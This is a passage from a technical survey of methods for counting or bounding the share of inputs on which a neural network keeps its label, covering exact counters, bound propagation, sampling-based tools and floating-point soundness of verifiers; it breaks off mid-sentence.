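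The theorem shows that no exact method is fast on every network, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. Some networks may still be easy. The theorem also applies only when the number of inputs can grow. On a fixed grid with two inputs, enumeration takes the same number of runs however large the network is.

Baluta and colleagues point out that no fast randomized method can approximate the count with a guaranteed small relative error for every binarized network unless NP equals RP, a class of problems that fast randomized methods can solve. Rare network errors make this hard, because a small relative error requires telling a count of zero from a count of one. The confidence bounds from sampling avoid this obstacle because they limit the error as a share of the whole region.

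### Binarized networks

Counting is most advanced for binarized networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1 and every node outputs a single bit. Each node only checks whether enough of its inputs have the right value. Baluta and colleagues work through a node with three inputs, all with weight +1, a bias of −2 and several real-valued scaling constants. After they rearrange the formula and convert −1 and +1 to 0 and 1, the node switches on when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.065. The sum is a whole number, so at least two of the three bits must be 1. The threshold incorporates the scaling constants, and no rounding conditions remain.

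Their tool, NPAQ, translates these thresholds into a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions. The translation adds helper variables, some of which can take either value without affecting the result. In one of their examples, a condition with one solution turns into a formula with two. NPAQ therefore counts only distinct settings of the input bits.

NPAQ's counts are approximate. Its counter adds random conditions, each of which removes about half the remaining solutions, until few enough remain to list. If n solutions remain after m conditions, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ. At the settings Baluta and colleagues used, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. If an estimate of 1,000 is within that factor, the true count is between 556 and 1,800.

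NPAQ produced estimates for 1,025 of 1,056 queries within 24 hours each. Some of these queries concerned hidden triggers or unfair treatment and covered up to 2⁹⁶ inputs, which no program could enumerate. The robustness queries were much smaller, allowing at most five flipped bits in a 100-bit image, or about 75 million inputs, yet they accounted for 26 of the 31 timeouts. One query timed out on a region of 161,700 inputs. The largest network needs about 51,000 multiply-adds per input, so a core that does a billion multiply-adds per second could enumerate that region in about eight seconds and the region of 75 million in about an hour.

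*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) obtains exact counts with binary decision diagrams. Each node in a diagram tests one bit, and the bit's value determines which of two arrows leads to the next test. Paths with the same remaining tests and outcomes share a node, which keeps the diagram small.

The condition "at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1" needs four points. Counting works backwards from the last bit:

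- At x₃, with one more 1 needed, there is 1 solution.
- At x₂, with one more needed, there are 3: two if x₂ is 1, because x₃ is then free, and one if it is 0.
- At x₂, with two more needed, there is 1.
- At x₁, there are 3 + 1 = 4 solutions.

The work depends on the number of points in the diagram, not on the number of solutions. A condition that at least 50 of 100 bits are 1 has more than 10²⁹ solutions but needs only about 2,500 points. BDD4BNN builds diagrams for each layer and combines them into one diagram per label, which together divide up the region. The combined diagrams can become very large, as these averages over ten images show:

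| Nodes per layer, from input to output | Bits flipped | Inputs in the region | Time to build the diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 30, 50, 50, 50, 10 | up to 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 minutes |
| 784, 50, 50, 50, 50, 10 | up to 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 hours, one image unfinished |
| 100, 100, 50, 10 | up to 5 | 7.9 × 10⁷ | 4.7 hours, four images unfinished |
| 100, 100, 50, 10 | up to 6 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | out of memory on all ten |

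Formal counting clearly succeeds in the first row, where checking the region one image at a time would take nearly four days even at a billion images a second. The region in the third row is four million times smaller, and enumerating it would take about 20 minutes at a billion multiply-adds a second, but the diagrams required far more computation because the layers are wider. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that the number of nodes per layer probably matters most.

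They also checked NPAQ against BDD4BNN's exact counts. BDD4BNN solved all 120 test cases and was 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ on average, depending on the network and the number of flips. NPAQ finished 115 of them, and 89 of its estimates (77%) were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count. The guaranteed rate is 80%, or 92 estimates, but a shortfall of three could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that the guarantee failed.

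Software errors can also make a formal count wrong. To guard against this, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built an approximate counter that produces a certificate, which a separate program can check. Their solver handles the thresholds directly instead of translating them into long logical formulas. On 960 robustness queries from the NPAQ benchmark, with 5,000 seconds allowed for counting, they obtained checked certificates for 827, while the earlier certified method obtained 41. During development, they found a bug in their own solver that ordinary testing had not easily revealed.

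A certificate confirms that the counter carried out its steps correctly, but the estimate still depends on the random conditions. Yang and colleagues used the same settings as NPAQ, so a certified count can still be wrong by more than a factor of 1.8, with a probability of up to one in five. Exact counters solved far fewer of the same 960 queries. Ganak solved 424, and PBCount solved none.

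## Formal methods that bound the count without finishing it

A formal count that runs out of time has still proved something about the inputs it dealt with. A partial formal result is a proof that covers some of the inputs in a region and leaves the others undecided. If a method has proved that S inputs keep their label and that U inputs change it, then

S/N ≤ R ≤ 1 − U/N.

The guaranteed bounds from sampling follow the same rule, with S = n − k and U = k. Partial formal results are just as certain, but one proof can decide millions of inputs, far more than the single input decided by each run of the network. The gap between the bounds is the fraction of the region that remains undecided.

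### Counts that stop early

Downing and colleagues explain that VerQ2's loop for counting misclassified inputs at a leaf can end early because time runs out or Z3 returns "unknown". The inputs found by then are real errors, but there may be more, so the count is a lower bound on K and gives an upper bound on R. When they tested the counter ABC in the same place, a count that stopped early gave a lower bound on R, because ABC was counting the inputs that keep their label.

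Suppose time runs out after the first two of network P's three routes, which contain 25 and 46 inputs. A count of errors has then reached 25 + 4 = 29, so R is at most 52/81, or about 0.64. A count of correctly classified inputs has reached 0 + 42 = 42, so R is at least 42/81, or about 0.52. The two counts together bound the true value, 0.63, from above and below, and the gap between the bounds corresponds to the ten uncounted inputs on the third route.

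VerQ2 stopped early on 41 of the 160 Parkinson's regions. Those runs averaged 1,088 seconds, so at most 24 could have used the full 30 minutes. The rest, at least 17, presumably ended because Z3 returned "unknown", in which case a longer time limit would not have helped.

An upper bound alone can leave R almost unconstrained. The result that VerQ2 reports for region 3 is even consistent with an R of 0.5. VerQ2 could often prove a lower bound as well. If Z3 confirms that a route contains no errors, every input on that route keeps its label, so those inputs can be counted towards the lower bound. This would require another call to a counter for each route.

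### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation can sometimes settle all the inputs in a box with one calculation. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each feature and works out, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for every node. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, the program uses the upper limit of each value with a positive weight and the lower limit of each value with a negative weight. For the lower limit, it does the opposite. ReLU, rounding and the ceiling of 7.9375 preserve order, so the program can apply them directly to both limits.

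In network P's region, again in units of 1/16, a runs from 4 to 12 and b from −8 to 0. The two hidden nodes then have these limits:

- The sum a + 2b + 4 lies between −8 and 16, so h₀ lies between 0 and 16.
- The sum −a + b + 8 lies between −12 and 4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 4.

P keeps label 0 as long as the margin y₀ − y₁ = 2h₀ − 2h₁ − 3 is not negative. The margin lies between 0 − 8 − 3 = −11 and 32 − 0 − 3 = 29. Since this range includes both negative and positive values, the calculation can't determine whether P keeps label 0.

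A lower limit of zero or more would have proved that R = 1. A negative upper limit would prove that every input changes label, but this can't happen in a region that includes the original input. Interval bound propagation over the whole region therefore either proves that R = 1 or gives no information about R.

As with any incomplete verifier, an inconclusive result doesn't show that the region contains an error. P's actual margin runs from −3 to 29. The method gives −11 as the lower bound because it treats the nodes as if they could take their extreme values independently. A margin of −11 would require h₀ to be 0 while h₁ is 4, but h₀ is 0 only when b is −4 or less, and then h₁ is 0 too.

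This looseness grows from layer to layer. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) give the example of a small network with two hidden layers whose output ranges from −33 to about 18.9. Interval bound propagation gives a range of −56 to 32, while CROWN, a more careful form of bound propagation, gives −42 to 24.3. Where a node's sum can have either sign, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. It can then write the output bounds as formulas in the input features, which keeps some of the connection between nodes that depend on the same features.

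### Splitting the region into boxes

Smaller boxes give narrower limits, so a program can cut up a region that it can't settle as a whole. Cutting P's region once along each feature gives four boxes:

| a | b | Inputs | Limits on the margin | Result | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | −4 to 0 | 25 | 5 to 29 | all keep their label | 0 |
| 4 to 7 | −8 to −5 | 16 | −3 to −1 | all change label | 16 |
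| 4 to 7 | −4 to 0 | 20 | −11 to 19 | undecided | 3 |
| 8 to 12 | −8 to −5 | 20 | −3 to 9 | undecided | 11 |

R is at least 25/81 because the safe box contains 25 inputs, and at most 65/81 because the unsafe box contains 16. That places R between 0.31 and 0.80, and the gap comes from the 40 inputs in the undecided boxes. Computing the limits for four boxes takes about as much arithmetic as eight runs of the network, which would have settled eight inputs instead of 41.

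Cutting each undecided box into four in the same way settles another 16 safe inputs and four errors. The bounds tighten to 0.51 and 0.75, and the gap halves to 20 inputs. One box that is still undecided, where a is 4 or 5 and b runs from −2 to 0, contains no errors, but its limits of −3 and 13 are too wide to prove this.

An undecided box counts towards neither bound, so an incomplete verifier can't distort the result, although it could in the exact splitting count by Marzari and colleagues. A weak verifier only requires more cuts. On a finite grid, the cutting eventually gives R exactly, since a box with one input has equal lower and upper limits. But if the program has to cut down to single inputs for most of the grid, it does more work than enumeration.

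### Branch and bound for probabilities

Computing limits for a box and cutting it up if they are inconclusive is known as branch and bound. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use it to bound the probability that a network's output meets a requirement. Their algorithm, PV, starts with the whole input space as one box and with 0 and 1 as bounds, then repeats these steps:

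1. Select the boxes with the highest probability, many at a time so that a graphics processor can handle them together.
2. Compute limits on the output for each box with CROWN or a similar method.
3. Add the probability of each safe box to the lower bound, and subtract the probability of each unsafe box from the upper bound.
4. Cut each undecided box in two and put the halves back among the boxes still to check.

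If all inputs are equally likely, a box's probability is its share of the inputs, and the result is a lower and an upper bound on R. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds hold after every round, so a tester can stop at any time. They also prove that the gap between the bounds shrinks towards zero if PV selects and cuts boxes suitably and the output has zero probability of lying exactly on the boundary of the requirement. To choose a cut, PV can use interval bound propagation to test quickly which feature would tighten the limits most if cut.

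PV is much faster than earlier methods that give guaranteed bounds. On the ACAS Xu robustness tests that Converse and colleagues had used for SpaceScanner, PV took 21 seconds on average, while SpaceScanner took 33 minutes. PV also took under a minute to solve some fairness problems that FairSquare, an older tool, could not solve in 15 minutes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to decide where to cut the input box. Their program runs the network on sampled inputs, keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree divides the box with cuts that tend to separate safe samples from unsafe ones. CROWN then checks every resulting box, so the bounds are certain even if an unlucky sample leads to poor cuts.

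On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the method took between 47 and 386 seconds per network and left gaps of 0.015 to 0.076 between the bounds. A basic branch-and-bound program that always cuts the longest side finished none of the nine within two hours. This is compatible with PV's 21 seconds, because PV can use a more careful rule for choosing cuts and the requirements differ between the two papers.

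Guaranteed bounds from different tools can be combined. For one of these networks, Li and colleagues proved that the probability of safe behaviour is between 0.9847 and 1. ProbStar, a tool that follows sets of inputs through a ReLU network, gave a range of 0.9337 to 0.9972. Both ranges are guaranteed to contain the probability, so it must lie between 0.9847 and 0.9972. If they were 99% confidence intervals instead, we could guarantee only 98% confidence in their overlap, because either interval could be wrong.

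The number of features remains the main obstacle. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Cutting every feature once produces 2⁹ = 512 boxes for that controller and 2¹¹ = 2,048 for the Parkinson's regions, where 11 features vary.

### CountingProVe

Marzari and colleagues designed CountingProVe for networks on which their exact splitting count takes too long. It counts the errors in one small box exactly and scales up the result. Each repetition has these steps:

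1. Try to count the errors in the current box exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second.
2. If time runs out, find some errors by random sampling and cut the box at their median along one feature, so that each side has about half the errors.
3. Toss a coin to choose one side, discard the other and return to step 1.
4. When a count succeeds after s cuts, multiply it by 2ˢ to make up for the discarded halves, then by a safety factor of 2⁻ᵝ, where β is a small positive number.

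The smallest result from t repetitions is the lower bound on K.

In network P's region, 15 of the 30 errors have a ≤ 6 and the other 15 have a ≥ 7. If CountingProVe cuts between 6 and 7 and counts either side, its estimate is 2 × 15 = 30, exactly K. If it cuts between 8 and 9 instead, one side has 22 errors and the other has 8, giving estimates of 44 and 16. Their average is still 30, but over many repetitions the smallest estimate would almost certainly be 16. A poor cut therefore makes the bound looser but not less reliable.

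The proof uses the estimate's average, which is K, the number of errors, before the safety factor and 2⁻ᵝK after it. Each error lies in exactly one of the boxes where a repetition can end. If that box is s cuts deep, the coin tosses lead to it with probability 1/2ˢ, and the error then adds 2ˢ to the estimate, so each error adds exactly 1 on average.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity has a probability of at most 1/c of reaching c times its average. A repetition's result exceeds K only if it exceeds 2ᵝ times its average, which has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵝ. The smallest of t independent results exceeds K only if all of them do, which has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵝᵗ. With the paper's settings of β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

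To get an upper bound on K, the tester runs the same procedure on the inputs that are not errors and subtracts the result from N. Marzari and colleagues claim the same confidence, at least 99%, for the interval between the two bounds. But each bound has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so the proof guarantees only 98.4% confidence that both are right. With 400 repetitions for each bound, the guarantee would be above 99%.

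Here are some of their results, with the number of plain random samples that would give a 99% confidence interval of the same width:

| Network | Interval for the share of errors | Time | Random samples for the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, true share 20.78% | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min | 5,200 |
| Two inputs, true share 55.22% | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min | 5,800 |
| Five inputs | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min | 5,000 |
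| Ten inputs | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min | 5,500 |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, five inputs | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min | 600 |

The sample sizes come from the normal approximation, which gives a 99% interval a width of 2 × 2.576 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the first network, p is 0.2078 and the width is 0.029, so n ≈ 5,200. At 25 microseconds per run, these samples would take 0.13 seconds, about 1/19,000 of the time CountingProVe took. Where a network's true share is unknown, the calculation uses the middle of the interval, except in the last row, where it uses the top end to be safe.

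CountingProVe took about a fifth as long as the exact splitting count on the two-input networks, and it finished on the larger ones too. But like plain sampling, it gives only a confidence interval, so it offers the tester no advantage over sampling, which is much faster. Sampling also needs no more draws when the network has more inputs.

CountingProVe doesn't help with rare errors either. Its safety factor is 2⁻⁰·⁰², or 0.986, so even when there are no errors, the lower bound on the correctly classified share is about 98.6% and the upper bound on the share of errors is about 1.4%. Reducing that upper bound to one in a million at the same confidence would take nearly five million repetitions.

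### ε-ProVe

ε-ProVe, a later tool from the same group, finds where the safe inputs are as well as how many there are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, also split the region into boxes, but they replace the proof for each box with a random sample. If 3,500 random inputs from a box all meet the requirement, ε-ProVe labels the box safe. If all of them violate it, the box counts as unsafe. Otherwise ε-ProVe cuts the box in two, and it stops cutting when a box reaches a minimum size set by ε.

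A safe label can therefore be wrong for part of a box. If more than 0.5% of the inputs in a box are errors, the chance that 3,500 draws miss all of them is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. These chances add up over all the boxes that ε-ProVe tests, but the total stays below 0.1% for up to about 41,000 boxes. So with 99.9% confidence, every box labelled safe contains at most 0.5% errors. If the safe boxes cover a share C of the region, this gives

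R ≥ 0.995 × C.

On the network where CountingProVe took 42 minutes, ε-ProVe found 335 safe boxes in 0.4 seconds. They cover 78.5% of the region, so R is at least 0.781 with 99.9% confidence. The paper gives the exact value as 79.1%. On ACAS Xu 2.1, ε-ProVe took 26.9 seconds to find 2,462 safe boxes, which cover 97.47% of the region and give a lower bound of 0.970.

Plain sampling gives a better bound on R for the same number of runs. The 335 safe boxes alone required 1.17 million draws, and the same number of draws from the whole region would show with 99.9% confidence that R is at least 0.791. For networks too large for an exact count, the paper uses a million plain samples to check ε-ProVe, and these took at most 0.6 seconds. ε-ProVe's advantage is its map of the safe boxes, which an engineer could use to restrict a device to those inputs or to retrain the network outside them.

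The paper also proves that ε-ProVe finds most of the safe inputs if they form large enough boxes. If every side of those boxes is at least k times ε, ε-ProVe covers at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the safe area, where d is the number of features. However, the theorem requires εᵈ to be larger than the permitted error share. With five features and a permitted share of 0.5%, ε must be more than about a third of each feature's range. No box can then have sides of 3ε or more, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any coverage at these settings. The limit of 0.5% errors per safe box doesn't depend on this condition.

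On two networks, ε-ProVe labelled the whole region safe after testing one box, and Marzari and colleagues confirmed both results with the formal verifier VeriNet.

### Sampled ranges inside bound propagation

PT-LiRPA (Marzari et al., 2025) uses random sampling within bound propagation. CROWN needs a range for the sum at each ReLU node to enclose the ReLU between two lines, and a wide range makes the lines loose. PT-LiRPA runs the network on random inputs from the region and takes the lowest and highest sums observed at each node as the range. It then calculates the bounds as CROWN does.

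A sample usually misses the true extremes by a little, so PT-LiRPA can widen each range by a margin. In the small network described earlier, the sum at one node in the second hidden layer can reach 22, but interval bound propagation gives an upper limit of 28. The highest value among 10,000 random inputs was 21.9, which the margin raises to 22.28. With such ranges at every node, the lower limit on the output improves from CROWN's −42 to −34.9, close to the true minimum of −33.

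Neither version of PT-LiRPA gives a bound that is certain to hold. Without the margins, it guarantees with a chosen confidence, such as 99%, that its limits on the output hold for at least a chosen fraction of the region, such as 99.9%. If no output within those limits changes the label, R is at least 0.999 with 99% confidence. About 4,600 plain random draws without an error establish the same thing.

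With the margins, the guarantee covers the whole region, so PT-LiRPA, unlike a small plain sample, can support the claim that R = 1. This guarantee depends on extreme value theory, which uses the spacing of the most extreme sampled values to predict how far beyond them the true extreme lies. The prediction assumes that the sums follow a certain kind of distribution near their extremes and that the sample is large. It can fail, as it does when the paper applies it directly to the small network's output and gets an upper limit of 18.83, slightly below the true maximum.

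The stated confidence is also a problem. If each limit has a probability p of being wrong, all 2m limits in a network with m nodes hold with probability at least 1 − 2mp. In one set of tests, on networks with 1,024 nodes per layer, the paper sets p to 0.01 and describes the results as having at least 99% confidence. By the paper's own formula, the guaranteed probability at that setting falls to zero once a network has 50 nodes. A 99% guarantee for a single layer of 1,024 nodes would require p to be about five in a million, which would make each margin about 2,000 times as wide under the margin formula. The margins in these tests already averaged about 8% of the lowest sampled value, even with 350,000 samples. Splitting the region adds to the problem because each new box needs its own sampled ranges.

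PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by CROWN and related methods, whose bounds are guaranteed. But its calculation doesn't support the stated confidence for networks of this size, so the gain is better read as evidence that sampled ranges are close to the true ones than as a set of 99% guarantees.

### Probability boxes

A tester may know only roughly how likely each input is. A probability box, or p-box, expresses this uncertainty with a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a value is at or below each threshold. For example, a p-box might put the probability that a voice measurement is at most 0.5 between 0.6 and 0.8.

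Splitting still easily gives a bound when the tester knows only limits on the boxes' probabilities. In the example with four boxes, suppose the safe box has a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and the unsafe box between 0.1 and 0.2. The label then stays the same with a probability of at least 0.4, the lowest possible probability of the safe box, and at most 0.9, which is 1 minus the lowest possible probability of the unsafe box.

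Existing methods pass probability boxes (p-boxes) through a network as sets, which gives guaranteed bounds that tend to be too wide. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) instead cover the p-box with sample points and run the network on those. They prove that a dense enough covering represents the output uncertainty accurately, and they bound the remaining error.

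That error bound depends on how densely the points cover the p-box, so a result widened by it is certain, unlike one based on PT-LiRPA's random samples. The number of points grows quickly with the number of features. A grid with 100 values for each of five features has ten billion points. Chwiałkowski and colleagues showed that their method works in practice on ACAS Xu, both as a standalone verifier and as a partial check on how much wider than necessary the set-based bounds are.

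## Whether a formal result holds for the network as it runs

A formal result describes a mathematical model of the network, and it applies to the program running on a device only if the model and the program assign the same labels. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore distinguishes two guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if its limits contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. If the program's output differs from the exact one, a bound on R can be false for the program even though the proof is correct.

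### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so a program must round most results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of rounding on SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). SoftSign always rises with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

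A small rounding error can invalidate a proof of robustness for the network as it runs. Suppose a classifier with one feature assigns label 0 when SoftSign(x) is at least 0.9375, and label 1 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, every x from 15 to 16 gets label 0, so a verifier can prove that R = 1 over that range. The 32-bit program gives label 1 to exactly one of the 1,048,577 inputs it can receive there, 15.00000286. For this input, x + 1 lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers and rounds up, which makes the computed quotient fall just below 0.9375.

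The order of addition can also change a label. Above 2²⁴, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Suppose y₀ is the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, and y₁ is 0.5. Adding from left to right gives y₀ = 0, so the network assigns label 1. Adding the two large numbers first gives y₀ = 1 and label 0, as in exact arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find inputs that contradict the proofs of two verifiers. They looked for images whose nearest misclassified input lies very close to the edge of the region being verified, where a tiny change in the network's output can change the verdict.

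### Networks built to fool verifiers

*No Soundness in the Real World* goes further by building networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them. The sabotaged digit classifier described earlier, which fails in 32-bit arithmetic, is one of five such networks. Each is an ordinary classifier with an added detector node that computes a sum like the one above. The result of that sum can trigger a shift of every output by one position, which gives almost every image the wrong label.

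Two of the networks change their behavior with the precision of the arithmetic, and three with the order of addition. The hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then a huge number ω, then −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the program adds ω before the ones, rounding removes each 1 in turn, so the sum is 0 and the sabotage switches on.

The study ran eight verifiers on 100 images, with these results:

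| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easiest | Order, middle | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

When a verifier missed the sabotage, it certified 94 to 97 of the 100 images as robust, about as many as for the original classifier.

Most of these sabotaged networks do misbehave when run. The easiest order-dependent network, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, labelled 0.11% of test images correctly when it processed them singly and 98.11% in batches of ten. The hardest one behaved normally in all eight environments tested, so the verifiers failed to cover an order that a program could use but none of these did. The detectors also need enormous weights, which anyone inspecting the network would notice. The study therefore proves that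 the guarantee can fail, but it does not estimate how often it fails for ordinary networks.

Interval bound propagation is practically sound if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the program. If the order differs, it can fail even on a sum of three constants. Computing (1 + 1) + ω gives exactly ω + 2, so the interval contains only that value, but a program that computes (ω + 1) + 1 gets ω. The tester therefore needs to know the program's order. *TAO* (2025) mentions a tool called FPRev that can work it out for a particular combination of software and hardware.

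### Planted counterexamples

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming error, which is hard to notice when no other tool can confirm or refute its proof. To catch such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of regions known to contain mislabelled inputs, so any verifier that certifies one of them is wrong. They trained 26 small networks to mislabel up to ten chosen inputs each while resisting attacks everywhere else, and kept only the 206 mislabelled inputs that strong attacks failed to find.

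Three well-known tools gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for networks with average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their average. On one such network with nine planted errors, α,β-CROWN falsely certified all nine regions in one mode and six in another. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely certified 29 of 30 regions across three networks, two of them vision transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither supports the transformers. No tool gave a false proof on the 16 ReLU networks with only convolutional or fully connected layers.

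Zhou and colleagues traced the pooling errors to a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. The library assumed that the pooling window always moves by its own width, and gave wrong limits when the window moved by a different amount. The developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though Marabou's developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

Two verifiers shared the faulty library, so their agreement was no evidence that either was right. A counting method that relied on such a verifier would count a whole box as safe even though the box contained errors, so its lower bound on R could be too high.

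### Certificates that allow for rounding

The most direct remedy is to verify the program's code instead of a model of the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

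*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gets useful results by adding an allowance for rounding to a simpler kind of proof, which uses a Lipschitz constant. This constant, L, is a bound on how much the margin between two outputs can change per unit of distance between inputs. In exact arithmetic, if the margin at the original input exceeds Lε for every competing label, all inputs within distance ε get the same label as the original.

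A program that rounds has no useful constant of this kind, because two almost identical inputs can round in different directions, which leaves a gap between their outputs that doesn't shrink with the distance between them. Murray therefore keeps the L of the exact network and requires that

margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every other input in the region. The exact margin falls by at most Lε between the original input and any other input in the region, so the program's margin falls by at most E₁ + Lε + E₂. If the measured margin is 2, Lε is 1.2, and E₁ and E₂ are each 0.1, the program's margin stays above 0.6 throughout the region. Both limits hold for any order of addition, and the method also checks that no value overflows.

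Murray first tested whether the allowances are necessary, by attacking the certificates of an earlier tool. That tool's implementation is formally verified, but it assumes the network runs in exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for distances up to about two millionths, and none at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then changed the digit classifier by adding a million to every node in the last hidden layer and having the output layer subtract it. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, and the accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers caused large rounding errors, which made at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates false. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates. The new method rejects all of these false certificates, and certifies nothing at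 the standard distances on the altered networks.

The allowances only slightly reduced the share of test images certified on most of the ordinary networks. For the digit classifier, it fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised it to 32.95%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. The theory has a computer-checked proof, but the program that issues the certificates does not, and some specialised hardware doesn't follow the rounding rules assumed in the proof. A certificate also proves only that R = 1, so it can't be used to measure R in a region that contains errors.

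### Exact models of fixed-point networks

Fixed-point networks are easier to model exactly, because their sums are the same in any order and rounding follows a simple rule. A proof over real numbers can still be wrong for them. Giacobbe and colleagues compared real-number verdicts with exact ones for 244 images of digits:

| Bits | Real-number verdict wrong | Median time for an exact check |
|---|---|---|
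| 6 | 28.3% | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 8.2% | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 8 | 3.3% | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| 9 | 0.8% | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 10 | 0.8% | 8 hours 58 minutes |

A verdict on the real-number network can be wrong for the fixed-point one in either direction. At 6 bits, a quarter of the images were robust in the real-number network but not in the fixed-point one, and 3.3% were robust only in the fixed-point one.

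Exact reasoning is also hard in theory. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that the yes-or-no verification question is PSPACE-hard when the conditions on inputs and outputs are formulas about individual bits. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder. In practice, the difficulty depends heavily on how the problem is encoded. *QVIP* (2022) uses a sound and complete encoding that translates the network into linear constraints on integers, which standard solvers can handle.

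An exact encoding also has to use the device's own rounding rule. VerQ2 rounds to the nearest sixteenth, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues model devices that drop the extra digits. With a = 16x₀, the node ReLU(0.1875x₀ − 0.125) from the earlier example stays off for every a up to 13 when values are rounded to the nearest sixteenth, but up to 15 when the extra digits are dropped. A count from VerQ2 may therefore be wrong for a device that drops digits, even with identical weights. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) describes earlier formal work as based on simple models of quantized networks, and presents the first encoding that precisely follows the scheme used in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

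### Running the deployed program

Enumeration and sampling avoid these mismatches if the tester runs the deployed program on the deployed device, because each recorded label reflects the program's arithmetic and any bugs. In the SoftSign example, enumeration would find the one misclassified input in 26 seconds at 25 microseconds per run. Manino and colleagues likewise used brute force to establish the correct verdicts for activation functions in their tests.

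This advantage disappears when the tester runs a simulation. A desktop program that rounds to the nearest sixteenth gives the wrong K for a device that drops digits, just as a formal model would. Ordinary software packages can also differ in their arithmetic. Murray ran the networks in NumPy because TensorFlow replaces the smallest 32-bit results with zero. The compiled and batched programs that could enumerate region 1 in minutes also lose the advantage unless they reproduce the device's arithmetic exactly.

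A tester can check a simulation by running a random sample of inputs on both the simulator and the device. If 300,000 inputs from a large region get the same labels on both, then with 95% confidence the two disagree on at most 0.001% of the region, and their values of R differ by no more than that. The result for the device is then a confidence bound, even if the simulated count was exact. The check is too coarse for region 2, where only one input in 7.9 million is misclassified.

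Running the real program doesn't fully solve the problem if its labels vary between runs. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied graphics processors that add numbers in whatever order parallel calculations finish. They tested a simple classifier that adds up 1,000 products, and found that an input very close to the decision boundary could change label as rarely as once in 1,000 identical runs. They could push such inputs to a chosen label at least 82.7% of the time by running large matrix multiplications on the same processor. Inputs slightly farther from the boundary kept their label in every order of addition.

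If a program can give the same input different labels on different runs, a tester could count an input as misclassified if any possible run changes its label. Every error found still counts, so the upper bound on R remains certain, but the lower bound does not, because an input that kept its label on one run may change on the next. If each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the label, the tester needs about 3,000 runs of that input for a 95% chance of seeing a change.

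Alternatively, the tester could measure the average error rate over inputs and runs. Random sampling can estimate this rate with one run per input, but the estimate applies only under the test conditions. The rate may differ when the processor is busier.

### Counts on different grids

For a box of real numbers, K and N exist only after the tester has chosen a grid of allowed inputs, and another grid can give another R. For network P, suppose the arithmetic is exact and only the spacing of the inputs changes:

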